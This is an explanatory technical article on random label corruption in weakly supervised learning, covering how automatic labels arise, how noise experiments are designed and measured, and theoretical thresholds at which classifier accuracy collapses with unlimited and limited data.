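# Random label corruption in weakly supervised learning: tolerance, sudden collapse and reliability

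## Automatic labels, random corruption and what counts as collapse

Classification means sorting inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the animal they show or emails by whether they are spam. In supervised learning, a model learns the task from training examples that each carry a label, usually the name of a class. Its developers then measure its test accuracy, the share of new examples that it classifies correctly. Traditionally, people label each example by hand. This is slow and expensive, and it may be impossible at scale when the task needs a doctor or an engineer.

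Many systems learn from automatic labels, which are training labels that come from a rule, metadata, another model or a program and that no person has checked. A model that learns mainly from such labels is a weakly supervised learner, though *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) uses the term for settings where a few trusted labels accompany many weak ones. Some automatic labels are wrong, and usually nobody knows which. To find out how much error a learner can withstand, researchers add random errors to the labels and measure its test accuracy. Accuracy often changes little as the first errors are added and then falls fast, which people loosely call collapse. Papers measure corruption in several incompatible ways and use "threshold" in at least three senses.

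### Where automatic labels come from

Hashtags are the largest-scale example. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook trained image-recognition networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. A photograph its owner had tagged #brownbear became a training example of a brown bear. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) describes how some tags, such as #repost, have nothing to do with the picture, while many tags that would fit are missing. A photograph tagged only #dog, for example, may also show children.

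A labelling rule is a short piece of code that a person writes once and a computer applies to every example. One rule in *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots* (2024) marks a user's question as "bug-related" if it contains the word "error", so it would also mark a question about how to word an error message. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) defines rules so that they may abstain on an example instead of labelling it.

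Another model's predictions can also serve as labels. To build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. The researchers trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of those scores and used it to filter 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. They chose the best version of the small model by testing it on the remaining 50,000 pages, treating Llama's scores as correct. This test measures agreement with Llama, so it would miss any mistake the two models share. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the same procedure for 500,000 German documents, with a newer Llama as the judge.

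Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. The result, a pass or a fail, can act as a training signal for a model that writes code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a compiler and test cases in this way for LeetCode programming problems, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Because unit tests check a limited set of cases, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes, a wrong program can pass them all.

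None of these sources makes purely random errors. The "error" rule, for example, makes the same mistake on every question of the same sort. Mahajan and colleagues wanted to know how much hashtag errors hurt, but describing those errors exactly was too difficult, so they injected random ones instead. Random corruption is a controlled substitute for mistakes that are hard to describe, and how well it represents them is a separate question.

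### The standard experiment

The experimenter takes a dataset whose labels are mostly right and replaces a fraction of the training labels, called the replaced share (r), with labels drawn at random. They then train a model on the corrupted data, measure its accuracy on a clean test set (examples with trusted, uncorrupted labels), repeat this at higher values of r, and plot accuracy against r.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran a well-known random-corruption experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Before training, each training image had a probability p of receiving a new label drawn uniformly from all ten classes, which it then kept throughout training. At every level of corruption, the networks ended up reproducing all their training labels, including the random ones. This is memorisation,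 which means fitting individual labels, even wrong ones, without learning a rule that carries over to new inputs. As corruption increased, error on the clean test images rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

Training accuracy therefore can't measure the damage here. The test set also needs to be clean because, if its labels were corrupted in the same way at r = 0.5, a perfect ten-class classifier would score only 55%, since 45% of the labels would be wrong.

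### Designs that look alike

The phrase "80% label noise" can describe quite different datasets.

In the replacement design, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used, the random draw includes the correct class, so some of the new labels are correct by chance. In the flipping design, every affected label changes to one of the other classes, so it is certainly wrong. Both designs are called "symmetric noise". In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) draw from all the classes in their main experiments, note that other researchers exclude the true class, and report results for both designs. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) defines symmetric noise as flipping. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) states that the draw includes the true label, then gives a formula that excludes it in the same paragraph.

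The difference between replacement and flipping matters at high noise levels. With ten classes and "90% noise", replacement leaves 19% of the labels correct and gives each wrong class 9%, so the correct label is still about twice as common as any other. Flipping gives the correct class and each of the nine wrong ones 10%, so the labels carry no information.

The dilution design keeps the original labels and adds randomly labelled examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 of these for each clean example. A dilution experiment can have the same proportion of random labels as a replacement experiment but far more correctly labelled data. Replacing 99% of 60,000 correct labels leaves 600 unchanged, while diluting them to the same proportion keeps all 60,000 in a dataset of about six million.

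Finally, the replacements can follow the dataset's own label frequencies, so common labels often appear as errors. Suppose half of a photo collection is labeled "dog" and 1% is labeled "otter", all correctly. If replacement labels are drawn from those frequencies, otter photographs carry the label "dog" more often than "otter" once r passes about 0.67, while "dog" remains the most common label on dog photographs at every r. The same r therefore means very different conditions for common and rare classes. Mahajan and colleagues drew their replacement hashtags from the overall hashtag frequencies but excluded the tag being replaced, so no draw could restore the original tag by chance.

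Uniform noise means errors that fall evenly over all the wrong classes, whatever the input. Replacement, flipping and dilution all produce it when the draw is uniform. Errors that favour particular wrong answers or depend on the input are systematic. Li and colleagues imitate one kind, usually called asymmetric or class-conditional noise, by relabelling deer as horses and swapping cats with dogs. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies from one example to the next within a class. According to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), this can be expected in practice because hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are mislabelled more often. In open-set noise, the input belongs to none of the available classes, so any label is wrong.

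### Converting between the measures

The wrong-label rate, w, is the fraction of training labels that are actually wrong. If the labels were all correct to begin with and the replacements are uniform over K classes, then

w = r(K − 1)/K.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the same formula for their experiments. With ten classes, replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the labels makes 18%, 36%, 54%, 72% and 90% of them wrong. In a flipping experiment, the stated noise rate is w, and the equivalent replaced share is wK/(K − 1). The gap between the two measures is widest with two classes. Replacing half of all yes/no labels makes a quarter of all labels wrong, whereas flipping half is equivalent to setting every label by coin toss.

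Automatic labels usually contain errors before an experimenter adds any. If a fraction e is wrong at the start, and a random fraction r is replaced with labels drawn uniformly from all K classes, the expected fraction wrong afterward is w = (1 − r)e + r(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, e = 0.2 and r = 0.5, w is 0.55, compared with 0.45 for labels that began clean.

For dilution, let a be the number of noisy examples added per clean one. Then r = a/(1 + a), or equivalently a = r/(1 − r). With ten classes and a = 100, r is 100/101, or about 0.99. Out of every 101 labels, one is clean and 100 are random, and on average ten of the random ones are correct by chance. The correct label is still the most common, with an average of 11 in every 101, compared with ten for each of the nine wrong classes.

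The label margin is the frequency of the correct label minus that of the most common wrong label, for a given kind of input. Replacing a fraction r of clean labels uniformly at random leaves a margin of 1 − r, regardless of the number of classes.

| Noisy examples per clean one (a) | Replaced share (r) | Wrong-label rate (w), ten classes | Correct labels | Label margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 50.0 points |
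| 4 | 0.80 | 72.0% | 28.0% | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 0.91 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 0.95 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 0.99 | 89.1% | 10.9% | 1.0 point |

At a = 20, there are twenty noisy labels for every original correct label, but on average two of the twenty are right by chance. The ratio of wrong to correct labels is therefore 18 to 3, or six to one, rather than twenty to one. With ten classes, this ratio must stay below nine to one for the correct label to remain the most common, because each of the nine wrong labels must appear less often than the correct one.

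### Three meanings of "threshold"

The unlimited-data threshold is the corruption level at which the correct label stops being the most frequent. Beyond it, more data of the same kind leads only to the wrong answer or to no answer. For uniform replacement of clean labels, the threshold is r = 1, which is a wrong-label rate of 1 − 1/K, or 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) derives the same limit for a class of noise-tolerant training objectives, and a much lower limit of 50% wrong labels for asymmetric noise. If every error assigns the same wrong label, that label becomes as frequent as the correct one when half the labels are wrong.

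Real learners fail sooner because their accuracy drops once the remaining margin is too small to detect with the available data. This drop is the limited-data fall. In the earlier case of 11 correct labels in 101, a single batch of 101 labels for one kind of input gives the correct class a lead of one label on average, but chance typically moves its count by about three, which hides the lead. With 10,000 such batches at the same corruption level, the lead grows to 10,000 labels and the typical chance movement only to about 300, so a simple count shows the lead clearly. The corruption level at which accuracy falls therefore depends on the amount of data and on how well the learner pools evidence across similar inputs.

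A third kind of threshold is a cut-off the experimenter picks, such as "within two points of clean". In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted some of the unit-test verdicts that a language model received during training. The average score stayed within one point of the clean baseline up to 20% inversion and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially from 40%. (A verdict has two values, so these rates correspond to r = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.) A one-point tolerance and a two-point tolerance would therefore give different thresholds for the same runs. The threshold also depends on which score is used. At 40%, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt fell, but the share it solved at least once in sixteen attempts matched the baseline. Plesner and colleagues say that the results establish no general tolerance threshold,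 and their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

### Steep curves and discontinuities

Accuracy can drop from 90% to 20% over a narrow range of r and still pass through every value in between. Calling the drop discontinuous is a stronger claim, because it means the jump would remain however finely the experimenter sampled r. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, use the physicists' term "phase transition" for such a jump, and expect it in a limit where model complexity and the amount of data both grow without bound. Experiments have finite data and usually test only a handful of corruption levels, so a plot of their results can't show whether accuracy jumped or fell continuously between two widely spaced levels.

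Some of the steepness comes from the choice of axis. On a graph of accuracy against the dilution ratio a, the range from 10 to 100 takes up nine tenths of the horizontal axis. On a graph of the same results against r, that range runs only from 0.91 to 0.99, so a gentle decline on the first graph looks like a sharp drop at the right-hand edge of the second.

The length of training also affects how accuracy falls as corruption increases. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks until they had fitted nearly all their labels, or for 500 passes through the data. For one simple network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, test accuracy at r = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 was 97.9%, 87.4%, 73.3%, 54.2%, 32.1% and 9.8%. Accuracy fell throughout, somewhat more steeply at higher r, with no plateau or sudden drop. Stopping earlier can give a different result. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise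 Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that clean test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth pass, then declined as the networks memorised wrong labels. After five passes, with 80% of the labels corrupted, the network still gave the original label for 83% of the corrupted examples. Similarly, in Martin and Mahoney's simplified model of training, the sharp transition may disappear if training stops early enough.

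A paper can use "phase transition" in its title without reporting a sudden jump. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) applies the phrase to a graph neural network, a model for data in the form of linked points, that predicts numbers instead of classes. As the share of noisy targets rose from 30% to 40%, 50% and 60%, the network's average squared error rose from 3.65 to 4.69, 5.02 and 5.23. The paper describes a gradual transition around 50% and warns against treating that figure as universal. The error increased more between 30% and 40%, but each measurement has a spread of about one point, so even that step is hard to locate.

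## Theory with unlimited data: when the correct label stops being the most common

With unlimited data, a learner can learn exactly how often each label occurs on each kind of input, so uniform noise does no harm as long as the correct label is still the most common. Proofs of this began in the 1980s with yes/no labels and now cover any number of classes and some deep neural networks.

### Two classes

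*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that picks one rule from a finite list. One rule on the list is exactly right, but each training label is wrong with probability w, independently of the others. In the paper's example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight, and labels are wrong when an inspector overlooks a stash or someone hides contraband in an innocent traveller's luggage.

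Often no rule fits all the labels, so the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its disagreement rate is therefore

d(1 − w) + (1 − d)w = w + d(1 − 2w).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a fraction w of the labels. As long as w is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often. At w = 0.3, for example, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 34% of the labels, compared with 30% for the correct rule. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this as random noise preserving the expected ordering of the rules. The noise does move their scores closer together, and at w = 0.5 all rules disagree equally often. Above that,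 the opposite of the correct rule disagrees least often.

The learner doesn't need to know w in advance, because the correct rule's disagreement rate is w, and the lowest rate on the list is an estimate of it. Computing time is a separate obstacle. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for a very simple family of rules, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

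The tolerance also depends on the errors being random. If an adversary can replace a fraction of the examples at will, and the learner has to find a rule with at most 10% error, the tolerable fraction drops from just under 50% to about 9%.

Angluin and Laird assumed that some rule is always right. In many tasks, though, the input doesn't determine the label. For example, one email can be spam while another with the same wording is not. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, picks the more probable class for each input and still makes some mistakes. *Learning with an unreliable teacher* (Lugosi, 1992) covered this case. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) restates the result that a learner that estimates the frequencies of the noisy labels accurately enough approaches the lowest possible error rate, provided both classes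 have the same wrong-label rate and it is below one half.

### Any number of classes

Priebe and colleagues extended Lugosi's argument from two classes to K. For a given input, let p_k be the probability that the correct label is k, and q_k the probability that the training label is k. Under uniform noise, a training label can be k for two reasons. The correct label may be k and have stayed in place, which has probability (1 − w)p_k. Or the correct label may be another class and the error may have landed on k, which has probability (1 − p_k)w/(K − 1). Adding the two and collecting the terms in p_k gives

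q_k = w/(K − 1) + [1 − wK/(K − 1)] p_k.

The first term and the factor in square brackets are the same for every class. When the factor is positive, a larger p_k therefore means a larger q_k, so the most common training label is the one the Bayes classifier would choose. The factor is positive exactly when w is below (K − 1)/K.

In terms of the replaced share, r = wK/(K − 1), the same equation is

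q_k = r/K + (1 − r)p_k.

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for some input, and 60% of the training labels are wrong, so that r = 0.9. The three labels then occur 35%, 33% and 32% of the time. The order is the same, but the first class's lead over the second shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.

At the threshold, every label is equally common. Flipping can pass this threshold, but replacement can't because r can't exceed 1. With ten classes and 95% of correct labels flipped, the correct label occurs 5% of the time and each wrong one 10.6%, so a learner that predicts the most common label is always wrong.

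Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, reached the same threshold by comparing whole classifiers. Their derivation implies that a classifier with true error rate R disagrees with a fraction w + [1 − wK/(K − 1)]R of the noisy labels. With two classes, this is Angluin and Laird's formula. The argument also applies to a learner that can only choose from a limited set of classifiers, because the one that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones.

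The proof by Ghosh and colleagues requires a symmetric loss. A loss is the penalty that training is designed to minimise, and it is symmetric if the penalties for all K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the model predicts. Counting mistakes, for example, gives a symmetric loss. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) proved that cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, can tolerate uniform noise although it isn't symmetric. Many papers had concluded that it can't tolerate even this kind of noise.

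The two results are compatible. A network flexible enough to minimise cross-entropy perfectly outputs the label frequencies q_k, and the largest of these belongs to the right class. But cross-entropy on noisy labels may wrongly order two networks that fall short of this minimum, which a symmetric loss never does. However, according to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026), the mean absolute error, a common symmetric loss, trains slowly and tends to underfit, meaning that the model fails to learn even the real pattern.

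### What consistency adds

The derivation shows that the true frequencies q_k identify the right class, but a learner must estimate them from a sample, and its estimates might be poor however large the sample is. Priebe and colleagues therefore require the learner to be consistent, meaning that the expected gap between its estimates and the true q_k, summed over all classes, shrinks to zero as the data grow. If the learner is consistent and w is below (K − 1)/K, its error rate on clean data approaches the lowest possible one, even if it doesn't know w or treat the noise specially.

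Priebe and colleagues apply this to deep learning by relying on earlier proofs that certain networks are consistent. Some concern networks with fewer parameters than training examples. Another covers a network with more parameters than examples, but only with a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. "Deep learning" in the paper's title therefore means networks that meet such conditions. A network trained until it has memorised every label, like those of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't automatically meet them.

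Priebe and colleagues point out that AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into one, tolerates noise up to the threshold if training stops at a suitable time and its component classifiers are rich enough, because these conditions make it consistent. Without them, it is highly susceptible to the same noise. Consistency isn't strictly necessary, though, since one type of decision tree tolerates noise up to the threshold without being consistent for every problem.

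The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Guarantees for a particular training procedure can cover much lower wrong-label rates. Priebe and colleagues compare their threshold with a proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak for networks whose training is stopped early. That proof guarantees robustness only up to a wrong-label rate of 1/(4(K − 1)), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is under 3%, compared with 90% for Priebe and colleagues' threshold.

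### Relative signal strength

Most real errors are not uniform, so some inputs lose more of their signal than others. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, measure the loss separately for each input. Their relative signal strength compares the lead of the top label before and after corruption:

relative signal strength = the minimum over classes j of (max q − q_j)/(max p − p_j).

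max p and max q are the probabilities of the most common label before and after corruption. The formula excludes any class whose leads are both zero.

In their three-class example, the second class is certainly correct, so the clean probabilities are 0, 1 and 0. After corruption they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second class's lead over the first falls from 1 to 0.3, and its lead over the third falls from 1 to 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio of corrupted lead to clean lead, 0.3. If corruption had made the third label the most common, the strength would be zero. Under uniform replacement, the strength is 1 − r for every input, because the noise shrinks every lead by the same factor.

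Noise that changes the label probabilities more can still leave a higher relative signal strength. Suppose the clean probabilities are 5%, 70% and 25%. One kind of noise turns them into 25%, 70% and 5%, and another into 10%, 60% and 30%. The second kind stays closer to the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Yet the first has a slightly higher relative signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67, because the largest proportional drop in the correct label's lead over any rival is slightly smaller.

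Zhu and colleagues use the measure to prove a limit for any learner that sees only the noisy labels. If the signal is absent or very weak on a fraction ε of inputs, no such learner can guarantee an error rate closer than ε(K − 1)/K to the best possible one across all problems of this kind. With ten classes and ε = 5%, that gap is 4.5 percentage points. A learner that ignores the noise and fits the labels as given can guarantee a gap of at most ε, or 5 points, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. More elaborate methods can therefore gain little in the worst case unless they have further information about the noise.

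Two theorems in the paper state when noise never changes the top label, which the paper calls immunity. If every input has one certain correct class, immunity requires only that the correct label remains the most common for each class and each kind of input, even if the errors are lopsided. For example, if 40% of cat photographs are labeled "dog", "cat" is still the top label for every clear photograph of a cat.

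Immunity for every possible problem, including those with ambiguous inputs, requires much stricter conditions. The errors at each input must fall evenly on all the wrong classes, and the correct label must keep a share above 1/K. Otherwise one can construct a problem in which two classes are almost tied and the noise changes which one is more common. Suppose 70% of a set of blurry photographs show cats and the rest show dogs. If 40% of the cat labels become "dog" and no dog label changes, only 42% of the photographs are labelled "cat", and "dog" becomes the most common label.

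In this theorem, the error rate may vary between inputs, but it must stay below the threshold for every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs whose correct label is "yes". The first makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the second makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of them. A rule that answers "no" to the first input and "yes" to the second disagrees with only 47.2%.

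Comparing two imperfect classifiers requires even stricter conditions on the noise. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that noisy labels are guaranteed to rank any two classifiers correctly, on every problem, only if the noise is uniform and its rate is the same for all inputs. If the rate varies, mistakes on cleaner inputs count for more, so the worse classifier can score higher even though the best possible classifier is unchanged.

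Zhu and colleagues call the transition at (K − 1)/K abrupt and expect performance to drop suddenly, because the most common label switches from correct to incorrect for every input at that point. With unlimited data, accuracy does stay flat until r = 1 and then drops. But the relative signal strength declines steadily, as 1 − r, and is close to zero just before the drop, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy with finite data will hold until the threshold or drop suddenly there. In the paper's simulations, accuracy stayed near its best level and then deteriorated sharply around the predicted point.

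### Labels that were already imperfect

The derivation does not require the labels to be correct at the start. Let a_k be the frequency of automatic label k on some kind of input, before the experimenter adds any errors. Uniform replacement changes this frequency to (1 − r)a_k + r/K. The difference between any two labels' frequencies is therefore multiplied by 1 − r, and the most common label stays the most common until r = 1.

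This applies equally when the most common label is wrong. If an experimenter replaces half of the "error" rule's yes/no labels at random, questions about how to word an error message still get the label "bug-related" 75% of the time. The corruption makes the rule's mistake less frequent, but a learner with enough data would still reproduce it.

The original errors thus limit accuracy, and the limit depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose two ten-class datasets each have 20% of their labels wrong. In the first, the errors are spread evenly over all the inputs and all the wrong classes. In the second, they are confined to a recognisable fifth of the inputs, all of which carry the same wrong label. With unlimited data, a learner could reach 100% accuracy on the first but only 80% on the second, whether r is 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

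| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-label rate at r = 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong-label rate at r = 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| Lead of the top label at r = 0 | 78 points | 100 points |
| Lead of the top label at r = 0.5 | 39 points | 50 points |
| Highest possible accuracy for any r below 1 | 100% | 80% |

In the dataset with the lower accuracy ceiling, the most common label also leads by more, so a learner needs less data to find it and could withstand more random corruption before its accuracy falls. Accuracy that stays flat as noise is added is therefore evidence that the automatic labels are consistent with one another, but it can't show that they are correct.

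Conversely, the accuracy ceiling can be high even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs in which human annotators got 40% of the labels wrong. They conjecture that the most common label is wrong for at most about 4% of the images, a figure they estimated by comparing a classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on noisy labels.

### Replacements that follow unequal label frequencies

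As with the otter photographs earlier, replacements that follow the dataset's own label frequencies can change the top label well before r = 1.

Suppose the top label on some kind of input leads a rival by a margin g, while the rival is more frequent in the dataset as a whole by d. Replacement shrinks the lead to (1 − r)g and gives the rival an advantage of rd. The original label stays in front while (1 − r)g is greater than rd, which means

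r < g/(g + d).

In a photo collection where half of the labels are "dog" and 20% are "wolf", d = 0.3. If 90% of the wolf photos are labeled "wolf" and 10% "dog" before corruption, then g = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. At r = 0.70, 41% of the wolf photos are labeled "wolf" and 38% "dog". At r = 0.75, the shares are 37.5% and 40%, so "dog" is now more common than "wolf", and adding more wolf photos labeled this way strengthens the wrong answer.

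If all the labels were correct at the start, g is 1. For this case, Hou, Qin and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* that a learner with unlimited data recovers every class exactly when r is below 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference between the most and least frequent replacement labels. Since d can't exceed 1, the learner always recovers every class if less than half of the labels are replaced. If some labels were already wrong, fewer can be replaced. With g = 0.8 and a rival that supplies almost all the replacements, the threshold is about 0.44.

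Rare classes fail first because they face the largest d. The most frequent class never fails, since every replacement draw favours it over its rivals. If the collection also contains 29% cats and 1% otters, and all the original labels are correct, the classes disappear one at a time:

| Class | Share of photographs | Loses to "dog" when r exceeds | Overall accuracy after this loss | Average of the four class accuracies |
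|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 1% | 0.67 | 99% | 75% |
| Wolf | 20% | 0.77 | 79% | 50% |
| Cat | 29% | 0.83 | 50% | 25% |
| Dog | 50% | never | – | – |

Even with unlimited data, accuracy can fall in several steps instead of one. The first step barely lowers overall accuracy, although the learner now misclassifies every otter.

The order in which classes fail depends on whether a draw can restore the original label. Mahajan and colleagues excluded the hashtag being replaced. With that design, in the same collection, the correct label stops being the most common first for cat photographs, at r of about 0.59, and last for otter photographs, at about 0.66. Cat photographs fail earlier because excluding "cat" removes a common label from the draw, which gives "dog" a larger share of the replacements.

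An experimenter who knows r and the replacement frequencies can undo this damage after training. Hou and colleagues subtract from each of the model's output probabilities the share that the replacements contributed, which is r times that label's frequency in the draw. The remainder is proportional to the original signal, so with unlimited data the correct label scores highest at any r below 1. An experimenter who added the errors knows both r and the frequencies, but someone who has inherited a set of automatic labels usually doesn't.

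### Unequal error rates with two classes

With two classes, errors that favour one label amount to two different flip rates. Let α be the fraction of dog photographs labelled "cat", and β the fraction of cat photographs labelled "dog". If a photograph shows a cat with probability p, it carries the label "cat" with probability

q = α + (1 − α − β)p,

which is a rearrangement of a formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). When α + β = 1, q equals α whatever the photograph shows, and the labels carry no information. If the flip rates vary between inputs, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires their sum to stay below 1 at each one.

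For the correct label to be the most common, even on perfectly clear photographs, α and β must both be below one half, which is a stricter condition than a sum below 1. On ambiguous photographs, "cat" is the more common label only if p exceeds a cut-off of (½ − α)/(1 − α − β), which equals one half only when the two flip rates are equal. In the earlier example, with α = 0 and β = 0.4, the cut-off is 83%, so a learner that follows the most common label calls a photograph a dog even when it has an 80% chance of showing a cat.

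Lugosi's result for unequal rates gives the cost of this shift. If α and β are both below one half but unknown, the error rate can reach the lowest possible one multiplied by

1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β)).

For flip rates of 0 and 0.4, the factor is 5. The product is the worst case for the error rate, although Priebe and colleagues write it as the value that the error rate approaches. The worst case arises when all the photographs sit just below the shifted cut-off, where the learner is wrong five times in six and the Bayes classifier once in six. If every photograph is clear, the unequal rates do no harm.

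Knowing the rates solves the problem, even when one of them exceeds one half. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, only 40% of clear cat photographs carry the label "cat", compared with 10% of clear dog photographs. A learner that knows the rates can answer "cat" whenever more than 25% of a photograph's labels are "cat", and so agree with the Bayes classifier.

Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, asked when a learner can do without the noise rates. They allowed any errors that depend only on the true class, as long as the noise isn't too heavy in a certain technical sense. The learner can then recover the Bayes classifier only when there are two equally common classes. In all other cases, different flip rates can produce the same noisy data but imply different best classifiers. This is consistent with the result for uniform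 noise, where the learner can ignore the exact rate because the errors are assumed to be spread evenly.

When the two classes are equally common, the overall share of "cat" labels is the right cut-off. In the example with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.6, that share is 25%. However, the learner has to know that the classes are equally common, and it can't work this out from the noisy labels alone.

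## Theory with limited data: where the fall starts and how steep it is

Uniform replacement does no harm until r = 1 if data is unlimited, but accuracy falls at a lower r when data is limited. A simple voting model gives the position and steepness of this fall.

### A vote among similar examples

Suppose a learner classifies an input by looking up m training labels of similar inputs and taking the majority, with a coin toss to settle ties. There are two classes, and 90% of the automatic labels are correct, with the errors scattered at random. After an experimenter replaces a share r of the labels with coin tosses, each label is correct with probability

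0.9(1 − r) + 0.5r = 0.5 + 0.4(1 − r).

| Replaced share (r) | Labels that are correct | Accuracy, m = 100 | Accuracy, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 52% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 50.8% | 56% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 50.4% | 53% | 79% |

The plateau exists because the correct label starts with far more votes than it needs. With m = 100, the expected vote is 90 to 10 in its favor before any replacement and 70 to 30 at r = 0.5. Chance typically changes the number of correct votes by only about five, so a wrong majority is very rare at either level. At r = 0.8 the expected vote is 58 to 42, so a shortfall of eight correct votes is enough to tie, and the learner gets about 5% of inputs wrong.

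m is usually much smaller than the dataset. If 100,000 examples fall evenly into 1,000 kinds that the learner can tell apart, each kind has 100 votes, so m is 100. A learner that treats more inputs as similar has a larger m and can withstand more corruption, provided those inputs belong to the same class.

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation to any number of classes by adding up the probabilities of every split of the votes in which the correct label gets the most. At a given r, accuracy rises with the number of classes because the wrong votes are divided among more labels. If all the labels were correct before corruption, 100 votes at r = 0.8 give an accuracy of about 98% with two classes and over 99% with ten.

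On three image datasets, the formula closely matched the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take exactly this kind of vote. Drory and colleagues offer it only as a first approximation for neural networks, which don't explicitly count votes. The formula also assumes the votes are independent, which they aren't when a labelling rule makes the same mistake on every similar input.

### Data needs grow as 1/(1 − r)²

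Let g be the label margin before corruption, which is 0.8 in the example. After replacement, the correct label leads by mg(1 − r) votes on average. When the two labels are almost equally common, chance typically changes this lead by about √m votes. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two:

g(1 − r)√m.

A ratio of 1.6 gives an accuracy of about 95%, 0.8 gives 79% and 0.4 gives 66%. To keep the ratio constant as r rises, m must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − r)². In the example, 95% accuracy takes about 420 votes at r = 0.9 and about 42,000 at r = 0.99.

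The same ratio explains why the fall starts at a higher r and is steeper when there is more data. With m = 100, accuracy drops from 95% to 60% between r = 0.80 and r = 0.97. With m = 10,000, the same drop happens between r = 0.980 and r = 0.997. A hundred times as much data therefore brings the start of the fall ten times closer to r = 1 and makes the fall ten times as steep.

By this rule, the evidence in n labels is proportional to n(1 − r)², while the number of untouched labels is n(1 − r). Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number of untouched labels to a tenth but the evidence to a hundredth, because nothing in the data marks which labels are untouched.

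This is also why dilution is much gentler than replacement. Adding *a* noisy examples for each clean one multiplies *n* by 1 + *a* and divides 1 − *r* by the same factor, so the evidence falls by a factor of 1 + *a*. Replacing labels to reach the same *r* leaves *n* unchanged, so the evidence falls by a factor of (1 + *a*)². For 60,000 clean labels and *a* = 100, *n*(1 − *r*)² is about 590 after dilution and about 6 after replacement. Rolnick and colleagues' test with 100 noisy examples per clean one is therefore much milder than replacing 99% of a fixed dataset.

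*On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) gives a guarantee of the same form for two classes. The extra error from a vote among k neighbours is at most exp(−kΔ²/2), where Δ measures how far the labels are from a tie. Halving Δ therefore requires four times as many neighbours for the same guarantee.

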